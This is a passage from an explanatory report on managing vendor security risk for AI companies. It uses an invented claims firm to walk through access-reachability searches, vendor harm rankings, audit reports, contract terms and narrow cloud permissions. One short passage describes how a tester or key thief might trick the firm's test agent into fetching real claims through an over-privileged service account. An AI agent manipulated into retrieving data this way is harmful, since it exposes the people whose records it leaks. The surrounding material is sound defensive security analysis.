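In symbols, let R₀ be the set of nodes that the grant opens directly. For any set of nodes R, let P(R) be the nodes that permissions held by members of R open, and K(R) the nodes that credentials stored in R open. Each round gives

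Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ P(Rₖ) ∪ K(Rₖ)

and the search ends when Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. It must end, because the set never shrinks and the company has a finite number of systems. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) uses a similar repeated walk to define the share of a network's machines that an attacker can reach from the first ones compromised.

The K term distinguishes this search from an ordinary access review. *Ontology-based Attack Graph Enrichment* (2022) states the underlying rule for a single machine: if an attacker can run code on it and a user's credentials are in its memory, the attacker obtains those credentials. Many arrows in a real network also depend on two conditions. For example, a key that works only from the company's own network is useless until the attacker also controls a machine there, so the search should add such an arrow only once both conditions hold.

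Read and write access also need separate nodes. Read access to a bucket exposes the secrets in it, while write access may let someone change software that others will run. In Cursor's chain, a read-only key eventually led to a write.

To find everything a vendor can reach, the auditor starts the search from all the vendor's grants at once, along with all the data and keys it stores. The search processes each node only once, however many paths lead there, so an ordinary computer can run it on a large company even when there are billions of possible attack paths. Counts that high are common in networks with millions of relationships, according to *The State of APM* by SpecterOps, which sells software for this work.

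Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, built such a graph at Microsoft Research for an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They found that an attacker who took over almost any machine could then take over many others by using the accounts of whoever was logged in. Removing a permission removes an arrow from the graph, so their software proposed the removals that would help most, and an administrator accepted or rejected each one. The accepted changes cut the number of machines from which a large-scale attack could start by 96%. That figure was calculated from one organisation's graph of Windows logins, not measured in real attacks or on vendors' keys, so it carries over to vendors less well than the method does.

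The reachable set is only as accurate as the arrows used to compute it. An expired key can add an arrow for access that no longer exists, but testing the key will reveal the error. Missing arrows are worse because some don't appear in any permission record. Microsoft gives the example of a person who uses the same password in two unconnected systems. An auditor should therefore treat a small reachable set as provisional.

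### Pellwick's six vendors

Pellwick has 11 resources that matter. Four are in its development environment: a labelling store with 5,000 past claims, a test copy of the agent, a store of model weights, and the build system. Three are in production or beyond it: the production servers, the live claims database, and connections to two insurers' own systems. Two others are the company's documents and its account with the model provider. The last two are on vendors' machines: the agent traces, and 30 days of live prompts at the inference host.

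| Vendor | What it opens directly | What the search adds | Resources reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical coders, who label claims | Labelling store | Nothing | 1 |
| Red team | Test agent | Labelling store | 2 |
| Inference host | Live prompts, model weights | Nothing | 2 |
| Tracing tool | Traces, model-provider account | Claims database | 3 |
| Integrator | Build system | Seven more resources | 8 |
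| Meeting-notes app | Company documents | Build system and seven more | 9 |

The red team has only a key to send questions to the test agent. But the agent looks up claims through a service account that can also read the labelling store, so a tester, or anyone who stole the key, might get the agent to fetch real claims. The tracing tool can reach the live database because the agent once printed its settings while investigating an error, and the trace recorded the database password.

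The meeting-notes app is the best example of why the search is useful. Pellwick's chief engineer connected it to her work account and gave it permission to read her documents.

- Round 1: one document is a deployment guide containing a static key to the build system.
- Round 2: the build system stores credentials for the test agent, the model weights, the model-provider account, the production servers, the claims database and the insurers' systems.
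- Round 3: the test agent's service account opens the labelling store.
- Round 4: nothing new turns up, and the search ends with nine resources.

Replacing the key would reduce the number of resources the app can reach from nine to one. Deleting the key from the guide would not be enough, because older copies may survive. Reviewers choose which grants to cut during a permission review.

The search can also work backwards from a chosen high-value target. A query in *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), a paper on AI agents for authorised attack testing, lists every identity that can reach such a target. For Pellwick's claims database, the list is the tracing tool, the integrator and the meeting-notes app, none of which needs live claims records to do its job.

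### Ranking vendors by reachable harm

Pellwick's managers could rank vendors by giving each resource a harm score and adding up the scores in each vendor's reachable set. This is better than counting resources, which gives a test agent the same weight as an insurer's claims system. They might give the insurers' systems 100 points, the claims database 80 and the production servers 50. The model weights and live prompts might get 20 each, the documents, labelling store and traces 10 each, the model-provider account 5 and the test agent 1. The build system would get no points of its own because the harm comes from the resources it gives access to, and the search already counts those.

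The sum assumes that the attacker finds every credential, which overstates the danger from a key buried in thousands of documents. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) instead gives each arrow a probability and computes the expected reach. The last column below is a rough version of this calculation, assuming an even chance that the attacker finds the key in the guide, spots the password in the traces or tricks the test agent. The integrator's figure is not reduced because the integrator uses the build system's secrets daily.

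| Vendor | Harm if the attacker finds everything | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | 266 | 266 |
| Meeting-notes app | 276 | 143 |
| Tracing tool | 95 | 55 |
| Inference host | 40 | 40 |
| Medical coders | 10 | 10 |
| Red team | 11 | 6 |

These scores are guesses, and different ones could change the order. The integrator stays first unless the attacker's chance of finding the key in the guide exceeds 96%. The meeting-notes app stays ahead of the tracing tool's worst case as long as the chance of finding the key is above about a third. The bottom two are too close to rank. The ranking is still good enough for its only purpose, which is deciding where to spend the first week's work.

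Ranking by spending would give a very different order. The coders and the inference host probably send Pellwick large invoices, while the meeting-notes app is free and wouldn't appear. Forrester recommends ranking by the sensitivity of the data, the power of the identity and how much the business depends on the service. Dependence matters for outages, but including it in the same score would move the inference host up the list for reasons unrelated to theft, so Pellwick should rank dependence separately.

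If some vendors are clearly more likely to be breached than others, multiplying each score by that likelihood improves the ranking, but customers rarely know enough to estimate the likelihood with any precision.

### The chance that some vendor is breached

Suppose each vendor has a probability p of a breach in a given year, and that breaches are independent. One vendor escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n vendors escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

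1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each vendor has a 2% chance of being breached in a given year, the chance that at least one of 30 vendors is breached is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. For Pellwick's six vendors, it is about 11%. The 2% is only an illustration, but the risk grows with the number of vendors, so a company with many of them should plan for a breach at one even if it trusts each individually.

The assumption that vendor breaches are independent is weak, because vendors share cloud hosts, login services and software libraries, and one break-in at a shared supplier can expose many of them at once. Suppose each of the 30 vendors has a 1% chance each year of its own breach, and all 30 use a host that has a 1% chance of a breach exposing every one of them. Each vendor's total risk is still about 2%. The chance of at least one breach falls to about 27%, because more of the breaches now happen together.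 But the chance of all 30 being breached at once is now at least 1% a year, when it would be practically zero if breaches were independent.

Shared suppliers make the 45% too high and the danger of a simultaneous loss much greater than the formula implies. Hacks can also cluster because attackers go after one kind of target. Arghire reported in early November 2026 that three developer infrastructure companies, WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, had disclosed hacks. Thieves hunting for AI access tokens had reason to try all three, so the cluster doesn't show that the companies shared a supplier.

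The NCSC recommends using supplier records to find suppliers that multiple vendors depend on, and sorting the inventory by the fourth-party field does this in minutes. If Pellwick's tracing tool and meeting-notes app turned out to use the same cloud host, an intruder there could start from both vendors' grants and reach 10 of the 11 resources, even though Pellwick would not have ranked that host at all.

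## Vetting vendors and writing the contract

Once a company knows which vendors could do it the most harm, it can vet them more closely, ideally before they get any access. Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024) analysed a survey in which 49% of vendor-risk teams could block a new vendor over security concerns, but only 28% could drop an existing one. RiskRecon, which sells security ratings, ran the survey and received only 112 responses. Still, the gap is easy to believe, since engineers resist losing a tool they depend on.

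Before signing, a customer can usually get some mix of a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, answers to a questionnaire and a summary of a penetration test. These cover the vendor's own security, not the access the customer is about to grant. Cursor would not have learned from even a flawless report on Fireworks that the key it issued gave access to a bucket of old agent traces containing passwords.

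### Reading a SOC 2 report

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accounting firm tests the measures, or controls, that a vendor uses to protect customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standard. The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, or only some of them. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

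KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) explains that the vendor's management chooses the categories, type and period of a SOC 2 report. A reader therefore has to check what management left out. Suppose Pellwick, the invented insurance-claims company, receives a Type 2 report from its tracing vendor in December 2026.

Pellwick should start with the system description, which sets the scope. If it covers the vendor's dashboard but not the grading service that uses Pellwick's key, the auditor did not test the part Pellwick cares about most.

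The next thing to check is the period the report covers. If it ran from January to March 2026, the report is no evidence about the eight months since. Vendors often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter," their own statement that nothing important has changed. Open Exam Prep's *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, points out that a bridge letter is not audit evidence.

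The test results list exceptions, which are cases where a control failed. Say the auditor sampled 25 former employees and found that two still had working accounts. That is 8%, but in a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 26%. Pellwick should ask whether anybody used those accounts and what the vendor has changed.

An audit report without exceptions may reflect good controls or weak testing. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns against auditors who rely on "inquiry", which means asking the vendor and accepting the answer, and against tests of a single case. KPMG sells these examinations and benefits if buyers prefer thorough ones, but the arithmetic supports its warning about single cases. If one in ten former employees keeps an account, a random sample of 25 will miss the problem about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵), while a sample of one will miss it 90% of the time.

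The report should also show how the auditor treated the vendor's own suppliers. With the "inclusive" method, the auditor tests the supplier's controls too. With the "carve-out" method, the report mentions what the supplier does, but the auditor doesn't test its controls, according to Openlane's *Audit Principles and Concepts*. The vendor's management picks the method. Fireworks' second break-in came through a cloud provider, the sort of supplier that a carve-out leaves untested. If a supplier is carved out, Pellwick can ask for that supplier's own report.

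Most readers skip the list of controls that the vendor assumes its customers will run. A tracing vendor might assume that customers limit their API keys and replace them regularly. Pellwick's key has no spending limit and no expiry date, so Pellwick would be failing to run these controls.

### ISO certificates and penetration tests

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that the vendor has a working system for identifying its risks and choosing controls for them. The customer normally sees only a certificate, with no test results, so it learns much less than it would from a good SOC 2 report.

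Thoropass' *Your Vendor’s ISO 27001 Certificate Might Not Mean What You Think* (2026) notes that ISO writes the standard, but independent firms issue the certificates. A buyer should check that the firm is accredited, that the certificate is still valid and that its scope includes the service on offer. A certificate that covers only a head office in Dublin is little use if an engineering team elsewhere holds the customer's data.

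NVISO's *Reviewing an ISO 27001 certificate* (2020) also recommends asking about key third parties and reading the Statement of Applicability. In that document, the vendor lists the standard's controls and says which ones it considers applicable. If a model host has excluded the controls on suppliers, Pellwick should ask why.

In a penetration test, hired testers try to break in, usually within an agreed time and against agreed targets. The vendor typically shares a summary instead of the full findings. A useful summary gives the dates, the targets, the number of serious flaws and whether the testers confirmed the repairs. The exclusions matter most, because Pellwick can't learn from a test of the public website whether one customer of the tracing tool can read another's traces, or whether a stolen staff login opens the store of customer keys.

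### Questionnaires and ratings

Security questionnaires rely on vendors to describe themselves, and few recipients trust the answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) traces their spread to a standard form published in 2005. In 2020, 34% of professionals said they believed vendors' answers, according to Cyentia Institute's *2020 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2020). In the 2024 survey, only 4% were highly confident that the answers were accurate. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, and 4% of 112 people is only four or five. Both figures measure opinion, not whether the answers were true. ProcessUnity's *The State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) found that only about half of companies measure how well their vendor assessments work, which is partly why evidence on accuracy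 is scarce.

Yes-or-no questions such as "Do you encrypt customer data?" invite a yes. Pellwick would learn more from a few questions about its own grant:

- Which of your staff and services can read our key in plain text?
- From which network addresses will you use it?
- How long do you keep our traces, including in backups and in any dataset you build from them?
- Which other companies store or process them?
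- If someone stole one of your engineers' logins tonight, what of ours could they reach by morning?

A vendor that cannot answer the last question has probably never worked out its own reachable sets.

Security ratings don't rely on the vendor's own answers. A rating firm scans the vendor's internet-facing systems for problems such as unpatched servers and gives a score. In the 2024 survey, 61% of firms used these ratings. But an outside scan cannot show which employees have too much access or whether a job's settings contain customers' keys.

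Even a very accurate rating would produce mostly false alarms, because breaches are fairly rare. Suppose a rating flagged 90% of the vendors that will have a breach in the coming year and 10% of the others. If 2% of vendors have a breach that year, or 20 of every 1,000, the rating would flag 18 of those and 98 of the rest, so only about 16% of the flagged vendors would have a breach. A bad rating is therefore a reason to ask a vendor more questions, but a poor reason on its own to reject it.

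### The Delve dispute

All this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American startup that sells software for preparing security audits, of arranging reports for audits that nobody had carried out. The writer, who claims to work for one of Delve's clients, alleges in *Delve* that the company fabricated evidence, drafted the auditors' conclusions itself and sent the results to firms that signed without checking (DeepDelver, 2026).

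The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to 494 SOC 2 reports. The same clumsy passage about security software appeared in 493 of them. All 259 Type 2 reports concluded that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and all left out the same word in that sentence. According to these reports, no vendor had lost a customer during the period. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system.

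In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It attributed the overlap to standard controls and to templates that auditors supply, and described its pre-filled board minutes as starting points for customers to edit.

Delve's explanation is reasonable for the matching descriptions, since companies on the same platform will often adopt the same controls. Matching test results are much harder to explain, because the auditor is supposed to write them after examining each company. If Delve's account is right, auditors must have replaced the drafted conclusions with their own. But DeepDelver compared some drafts with the published reports and found that only the signature differed.

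In early April, Delve published a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote that the company had grown too fast and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free re-audits and halting automation that touched audit work. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. The statement identifies the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own, which supports the documents' authenticity but not everything DeepDelver infers from them.

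The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Neither the removal nor the re-audits are a finding of fraud, and the accusations remain disputed.

The customers involved in the dispute may have good security. One of them, Scape, stated in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. But if a compliance report turns out to be worthless, its reader still doesn't know whether the vendor is secure. Companies that relied on a flawed certification may also be liable for it, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

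Accountants were worried about hurried audits before the Delve story broke. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, auditors complained of template reports that differed only in the client's logo. The AICPA has since changed its peer reviews, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. In May, the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Reviewers who see warning signs may now compare about five files from different partners, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A clean peer review from before this change is weaker evidence about a high-volume firm.

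A customer can make a similar comparison between two reports in minutes, since a company with 30 vendors may well have several from the same audit firm. The customer can also look up the auditor. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a study for a compliance-software company, searched 24,041 peer-review records and identified 261 firms that issue SOC 2 reports. KPMG estimates that a quick, well-prepared engagement takes about twelve weeks, so a report promised within days is suspect.

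### Why the reports are still worth asking for

In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, argues that most vendors hire credible auditors and that SOC 2 gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit. The AICPA has a stake in that being true, and Pawlicki gives no figures. But a sound Type 2 report includes an outsider's repeated tests of the same controls over months, which the other documents lack. A vendor that has been through one has at least had to write down who can reach customer data and show an auditor some proof.

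The customer can also use the report to negotiate the contract. Pellwick learned only from the report of the exception about former employees' accounts, so it can ask for a clause requiring the vendor to close such accounts within a day.

Some vendors refuse to share any information, and a large one may not care about losing a small customer. The *Third-Party Relationships FAQ* (2020) from the OCC, an American bank regulator, advised banks facing this problem with a critical supplier to find other ways to analyse the vendor, add their own controls, prepare for interruptions and record why they went ahead. Newer guidance has replaced the FAQ, but the advice is still sound. For an AI company, adding controls mostly means giving the vendor credentials with fewer permissions and access to less data.

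### Contract terms that affect access

A contract can reduce what the vendor holds when a break-in happens and how long the customer waits to hear about it, though it can't stop the break-in itself. The table lists terms that Pellwick might request from its tracing vendor. The last column is a judgement about what a small customer can expect, not a survey result.

| Term | Pellwick's request | Chance for a small customer |
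|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Use the traces and key only to score Pellwick's agent, never to train models | Good |
| Named people | List the staff who can open Pellwick's traces, and report departures within a day | Good with a contractor, poor with a software company |
| Subcontractor approval | Give 30 days' notice of a new fourth party, with a right to object and leave | Good for notice, poor for a veto |
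| Logs on request | Supply records of each use of the key and each staff view of the traces within two days | Fair, sometimes at extra cost |
| Audit rights | Send a new SOC 2 report every year, and allow an inspection after a breach | Good for the report, poor for the inspection |
| Notice of an incident | Tell Pellwick within 24 hours of suspecting one | Poor for 24 hours, fair for 72 |
| Deletion | Delete traces after 30 days and backups after 90, and confirm it in writing | Good for a deadline, fair for these ones |
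| Help with cut-off | Provide a contact who answers at night, and a list of remaining keys and copies | Fair |

The notice clause needs the most careful drafting, because the event that starts the clock matters more than the number of hours. Many contracts start it when the vendor confirms that a breach affected this customer's data. Fireworks took 27 days from finding the first misuse to telling Notion, and such a clause might not have shortened the wait at all. Pellwick should ask for notice when the vendor suspects that someone has misused any credential that can reach Pellwick's data or keys. This will cause false alarms, and the vendor will object to them, but replacing a key after a false alarm takes little effort.

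Notice periods also add up along the supply chain. If the tracing vendor's cloud host, the tracing vendor and Pellwick each have 72 hours to tell the next company, an insurer at the end of the chain could learn of a break-in at the host nine days after the host did. In a survey described in Ponemon Sullivan Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*, only 41% of organisations received incident alerts from their third parties. Only 42% assessed the risk from subcontractors, and nearly half of those did so only for critical suppliers.

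Where EU data-protection law applies, even small customers can get important protections through a standard contract. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a written contract with any vendor that processes personal data for it. The vendor may act only on documented instructions, needs authorisation for subcontractors, must delete or return the data when the service ends and must allow audits. Article 33(2) requires the vendor to report personal-data breaches to the customer "without undue delay". Since every business customer needs these terms, vendors usually publish a standard agreement, which a two-person startup can accept online. The agreement covers only personal data, so Pellwick should ask to extend the notice and deletion clauses to its keys, source code and model weights.

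Vendors also tend to cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. For a tool that costs $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400, far less than the cost of notifying 100,000 people of a breach. Recovering money afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for limiting access.

Small customers can share the work of vetting. The OCC's *Third-Party Relationships FAQ* (2017), also since replaced, encouraged small banks that use the same supplier to pool their reviews, but warned that a bank with a customised product might still have to do some vetting of its own. Similarly, ten AI companies that use the same tracing tool could split the cost of a security review, but each would still have to check what its own key gives access to.

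### Who has a legal duty to check vendors

Most of the relevant laws bind the customer and affect the vendor through the contract. The table lists the main ones for companies that build or buy AI.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Articles 28–30 | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | Checks on technology suppliers before signing, and set contract terms | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
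| EU NIS2 Directive, Articles 21(2)(d) and 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing | Security measures covering direct suppliers, and a warning to authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | National laws were due by 17 October 2024, and many countries were late |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Applies since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
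| US interagency guidance on third parties (2023) | Banks under federal supervision | Risk management from planning to termination | Supervisory guidance, not a law |
| US Safeguards Rule, 16 CFR 314.4(f) | Non-bank financial firms, such as mortgage lenders | Capable vendors, safeguards in contracts and periodic reassessment | In force |
| US health-privacy rules (HIPAA), 45 CFR 164.504(e) and 164.410 | Health insurers, care providers and vendors that handle their patient data | A contract limiting use of the data, and notice of a breach within 60 days at most | In force |
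| New York's 23 NYCRR 500.11 | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | A written policy on vetting vendors and on contract protections | In force |

DORA has the most detailed contract rules. Under Article 30(2), every contract for technology services must cover, among other things, where the supplier processes data, how the customer gets it back and what help the supplier gives in an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, Article 30(3) adds rights of inspection and audit, and an exit plan with a transition period. Pellwick is not a financial firm, but if an EU insurer buys its agent, the insurer has to put these terms in their contract. Pellwick would then need matching terms from its own vendors, or it couldn't deliver the inspections it had promised.

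NIS2 is less specific, but a 2024 implementing regulation sets contract terms for cloud providers, managed service providers and some other digital businesses. Where appropriate, their contracts with suppliers must cover incident notice, subcontracting, the return or disposal of data when the contract ends, and a right to audit the supplier or receive audit reports. The option of a report helps small companies, which can seldom get an audit. A model host that serves EU customers may well count as a cloud provider, depending on its service and on national law.

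The AI Act does not define "adequate". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives more detail, but it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to limit access to unreleased models' weights to the people and software that need it, and to review that access at least every six months. They also commit to background checks on employees and contractors who could reach those weights. These measures concern weights, so they would do little to prevent a leak of agent traces like Cursor's.

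The United States has no general law on supplier security, so the duties depend on the industry. If a Pellwick customer is an American health insurer, its claims contain patient data, so Pellwick needs a HIPAA contract with its tracing vendor before any trace containing that data leaves the company. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but it does not prescribe terms for their vendors.

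The American bank guidance is the broadest in one respect, because under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, a third-party relationship may exist without a contract or any payment. If a bank employee connected a free app to a work account, as an employee did at Vercel, the bank would struggle to argue that the app's maker was not a third party. The guidance was still the reference text in May 2026, when four trade groups published joint recommendations in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026).

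Companies outside these rules can borrow from NIST SP 800-161, the US standards institute's guide to supply-chain risk. It is written for federal agencies, and private companies follow it by choice or because a contract requires it. The guide covers decisions at every level, from the board to individual systems, and advises buyers to make their main contractors pass security requirements on to subcontractors. At more than 300 pages, it is too much for a company of Pellwick's size to adopt whole. Its template for assessing a supplier is a reasonable place to start if Pellwick adds the questions about its own keys and traces.

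## Scoping vendor permissions in development and production

The permissions a customer attaches to a vendor's credentials determine what a thief could do with them. A contract that forbids the vendor to misuse its access would not stop the thief.

Official guidance on permissions starts from least privilege. *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of security measures for federal agencies from the US standards institute NIST, lists the rule as control AC-6 and applies it to both development and live operation. Private companies can follow the catalogue voluntarily. Auditors who cite it should use release 5.2.0, the version in *Access Control*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

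### From a task to a grant

An engineer who follows a vendor's setup guide will usually grant whatever the guide asks for. Working from the task gives a smaller grant. Pellwick, the invented insurance-claims company, could take six steps for its inference host, which runs Pellwick's model:

1. Write the task in one sentence: the host loads the approved version of the model whenever it starts a server.
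2. List the operations the task needs, which are seeing the file names in one folder and reading the files.
3. Put those files in a separate cloud account (Google calls it a project) with nothing else in it.
4. Give the permission to one named identity at the host.
5. Add conditions, such as the network addresses that requests must come from.
6. Set a date when the permission ends.

Writing down the task sometimes shows that the vendor doesn't need access to the customer's storage. Fireworks AI, for example, used to read training data directly from customers' storage. It has retired that feature and now tells customers to run the training script in their own environment and send the data in small batches. Fireworks AI still sees the data, but it no longer needs permission to access their storage.

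The separate account limits the damage from mistakes in the other steps. If Pellwick grants the host too much access inside an account that contains one folder of model files, the host can still reach only those files. NIST recommends "separate processing domains" for a similar reason. Uber's separate environment for Fireworks limited the October theft in the same way.

The first list of permitted operations often omits something the vendor's software needs. Pellwick should run a trial before launch, check which requests the cloud provider denies, and add only the operations the task requires. An engineer who first encounters a denied request during an outage will probably grant every permission and plan to fix it later.

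### One policy, line by line

At present the host can read Pellwick's whole store of model weights, including versions that Pellwick has not released. The new policy, in plain words, is:

| Line | Policy for the inference host |
|---|---|
| Who | The host's model-loading service, when it is working for Pellwick |
| Actions | List and read files |
| Resource | The folder "approved" in the bucket "pellwick-serving" |
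| Network | Only from 203.0.113.16 to 203.0.113.31, the host's own addresses |
| End date | 31 March 2027, 23:59 UTC |
| Session | One hour at most, after which the service must prove its identity again |
| Everything else | Refused |

Naming the service in the permission excludes the host's other programs and its employees. The words "when it is working for Pellwick" guard against another customer of the host entering Pellwick's bucket as its own. Without them, the host's software, which has access to the bucket, would fetch Pellwick's model for that customer. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. For vendors that use Amazon's cloud, AWS recommends an external ID, an identifier that the vendor assigns to each customer and includes in its requests. The ID prevents mix-ups between customers, but it isn't secret, and an attacker who controls the vendor's software can supply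 the right one.

Vendors' instructions differ on this point. By August 2026, Fireworks AI's *Bring Your Own Bucket (BYOB)*, the guide to a feature it later retired, told customers with Amazon storage to check both the Fireworks identity and their own account number. The May version gave everyone the same value instead, so customers who followed it relied on Fireworks' software to keep them apart. In August, customers with Google storage still had to rely on a check by Fireworks.

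Read access is enough to copy the model, as Cursor found with its read-only bucket. Withholding write access prevents a worse attack, in which a thief replaces the approved model with an altered one that the host would then run.

In Amazon S3, permission to list files applies to the whole bucket, so the host can see the name of every file unless Pellwick adds a condition that limits listing to one folder. If Pellwick encrypts the files with its own key, the host also needs permission to decrypt with that key, but not with any other.

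The network line works only if the host sends its requests from fixed addresses, which many vendors don't. It also can't replace the identity check. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes an approach in which a company assumes an attacker is already on its network and checks each request. One of its principles is that "Network location alone does not imply trust."

Limits of this kind are becoming more common. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a study of thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that 55% of organisations on AWS restricted some access by network or account, up from 40% in 2025. Most set the restrictions on individual buckets, and only 2.3% used the main company-wide method, so a new bucket at most of these companies probably starts without the restriction.

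AWS publishes a sample policy that allows access only between two dates. Pellwick should have its cloud check the end date on every request. If the cloud checked it only when a session started, a session that began at 23:58 on the last day could continue for most of another hour.

An end date closes grants that customers forget. Fireworks AI has retired a feature, but says the permissions customers set up for the feature "remain active until you remove them". A customer who forgot the grant has therefore left storage open to a vendor that no longer needs access and that had two break-ins in October. An end date will also stop a legitimate job if nobody renews the grant, so the owner needs a reminder a few weeks ahead.

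**Session.** The host gets a credential that expires after an hour and requests another if it still has work to do.

AWS denies any request that no policy allows, but a second policy, perhaps one that an engineer wrote years ago, may allow more. Because an explicit deny overrides any permission, Pellwick should add one that blocks any request the host's identity makes for data outside this folder, from any other address, or on any other date.

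### What a broader grant would expose

Suppose the engineer had been in a hurry and created a static key for the host in Pellwick's main development account.

| Line | Over-broad version | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone with the key | Thieves, former employees of the host, anyone who finds the key in a log |
| Actions | Read, write and delete | Tampering with the model, or destroying it |
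| Resource | Every bucket in the account | 5,000 past claims and all unreleased models |
| Network | Anywhere | Use from the thief's own machine |
| End date | None | Access after the contract ends |

In Pellwick's ranking of vendors by reachable harm, the host scored 40 points, 20 each for model weights and the live prompts it stores. The broad key adds past claims, which brings the total to 50. If one bucket also contains a backup of the build system's settings, the thief gets the credentials for the production servers, the claims database and the insurers' systems. The score then rises to 286, higher than any vendor's in the original ranking, even without counting the danger of a tampered model.

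Broad permissions often come from vendors' sample policies. Roboflow, which sells tools for preparing image datasets, publishes one that lets it read every file in a bucket. Ultralytics' *Amazon S3 Integration*, a guide for a platform that trains image-recognition models, includes the same read access and an optional permission to list all the customer's buckets, but its write permission covers little more than folders for generated images. A customer can use these samples fairly safely by creating a separate bucket for each vendor that contains only what that vendor needs.

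Datadog (2024) provides the most direct measurement of vendors' permissions. It found that 10% of third-party integrations could read all the data in the customer's AWS account or take over the account. The 2026 study doesn't report a comparable figure, so it is unclear whether vendors' permissions have narrowed since.

NIST also has a stricter option, AC-6(6), which prohibits outsiders from having privileged (administrator-level) access. However, a company may treat contractors as equivalent to employees, which exempts them from the ban. An auditor should ask which contractors the company has reclassified and why.

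### Four kinds of credential

The same permissions can come with a credential that is easy or hard to misuse.

| Credential | What a thief needs | How long it works | Good use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | A copy of the key | Until someone revokes or replaces it | Vendors that support nothing else |
| Network-restricted key | A copy, plus a machine at an approved address | Until someone revokes or replaces it | Vendors with fixed addresses |
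| Short-lived credential through identity federation | A copy of a current token, or control of the system that requests tokens | Often an hour | Automated jobs |
| Approval for each session | A session that someone has approved, or an approver to deceive | One session | Integrators and occasional repairs |

With identity federation, the customer's cloud accepts proof of identity from an outside issuer, so the vendor has no permanent secret to store. Pellwick's host would get access as follows:

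1. The model-loading service asks its own cloud provider for a signed token that names the service and Pellwick's customer number.
2. It sends the token to Pellwick's cloud provider and asks to use the role Pellwick created.
3. Pellwick's provider checks the signature, the service and the customer number, then issues a credential that lasts an hour.
4. The service reads the model files, and Pellwick's provider checks each request against the policy.

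AWS's *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* (2023) advises customers to avoid giving vendors long-term credentials and to remove a role once the vendor no longer needs access. Roboflow offers both roles and static keys, and recommends roles for most teams while describing keys as the simplest to set up. Ultralytics rejects temporary credentials because they expire while a dataset is still connected. This is a limitation of Ultralytics' software, since a program can request a new credential when the old one expires, as Fireworks' software did. Customers who still want to use Ultralytics can create a separate user for it, restrict that user to one bucket and replace the key regularly.

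Static keys are especially common for AI models. Datadog found that nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini had long-lived keys for it, compared with 17% for Amazon's Bedrock. Microsoft's Azure creates permanent keys by default for its AI resources, and 97% of organisations using them keep the default. These large differences between providers suggest that customers mostly accept whatever is easiest.

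Pellwick's tracing tool has a static key of this kind, which can call any model with no spending limit. If the model provider doesn't offer federation, Pellwick can still restrict the key to the one model that grades answers and set a daily cap. If grading normally costs $40 a day, a cap of $80 leaves room for busy days. Greig reports that thieves who resell model access can run up large charges within hours, so a monthly cap or an alert that somebody reads the next morning would protect Pellwick much less.

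Approval for each session is the strictest of the four. NIST recommends granting access session by session, and says that permission for one resource should not automatically grant access to another. Software can make those decisions, but a person can also judge whether the work makes sense. Human approval would suit an integrator who deploys twice a week, but not an inference host that starts servers at all hours. An approver who gets 50 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. NIST and 24 collaborators have built 19 example zero-trust systems using commercial products, so the technology is available.

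### How long a stolen credential works

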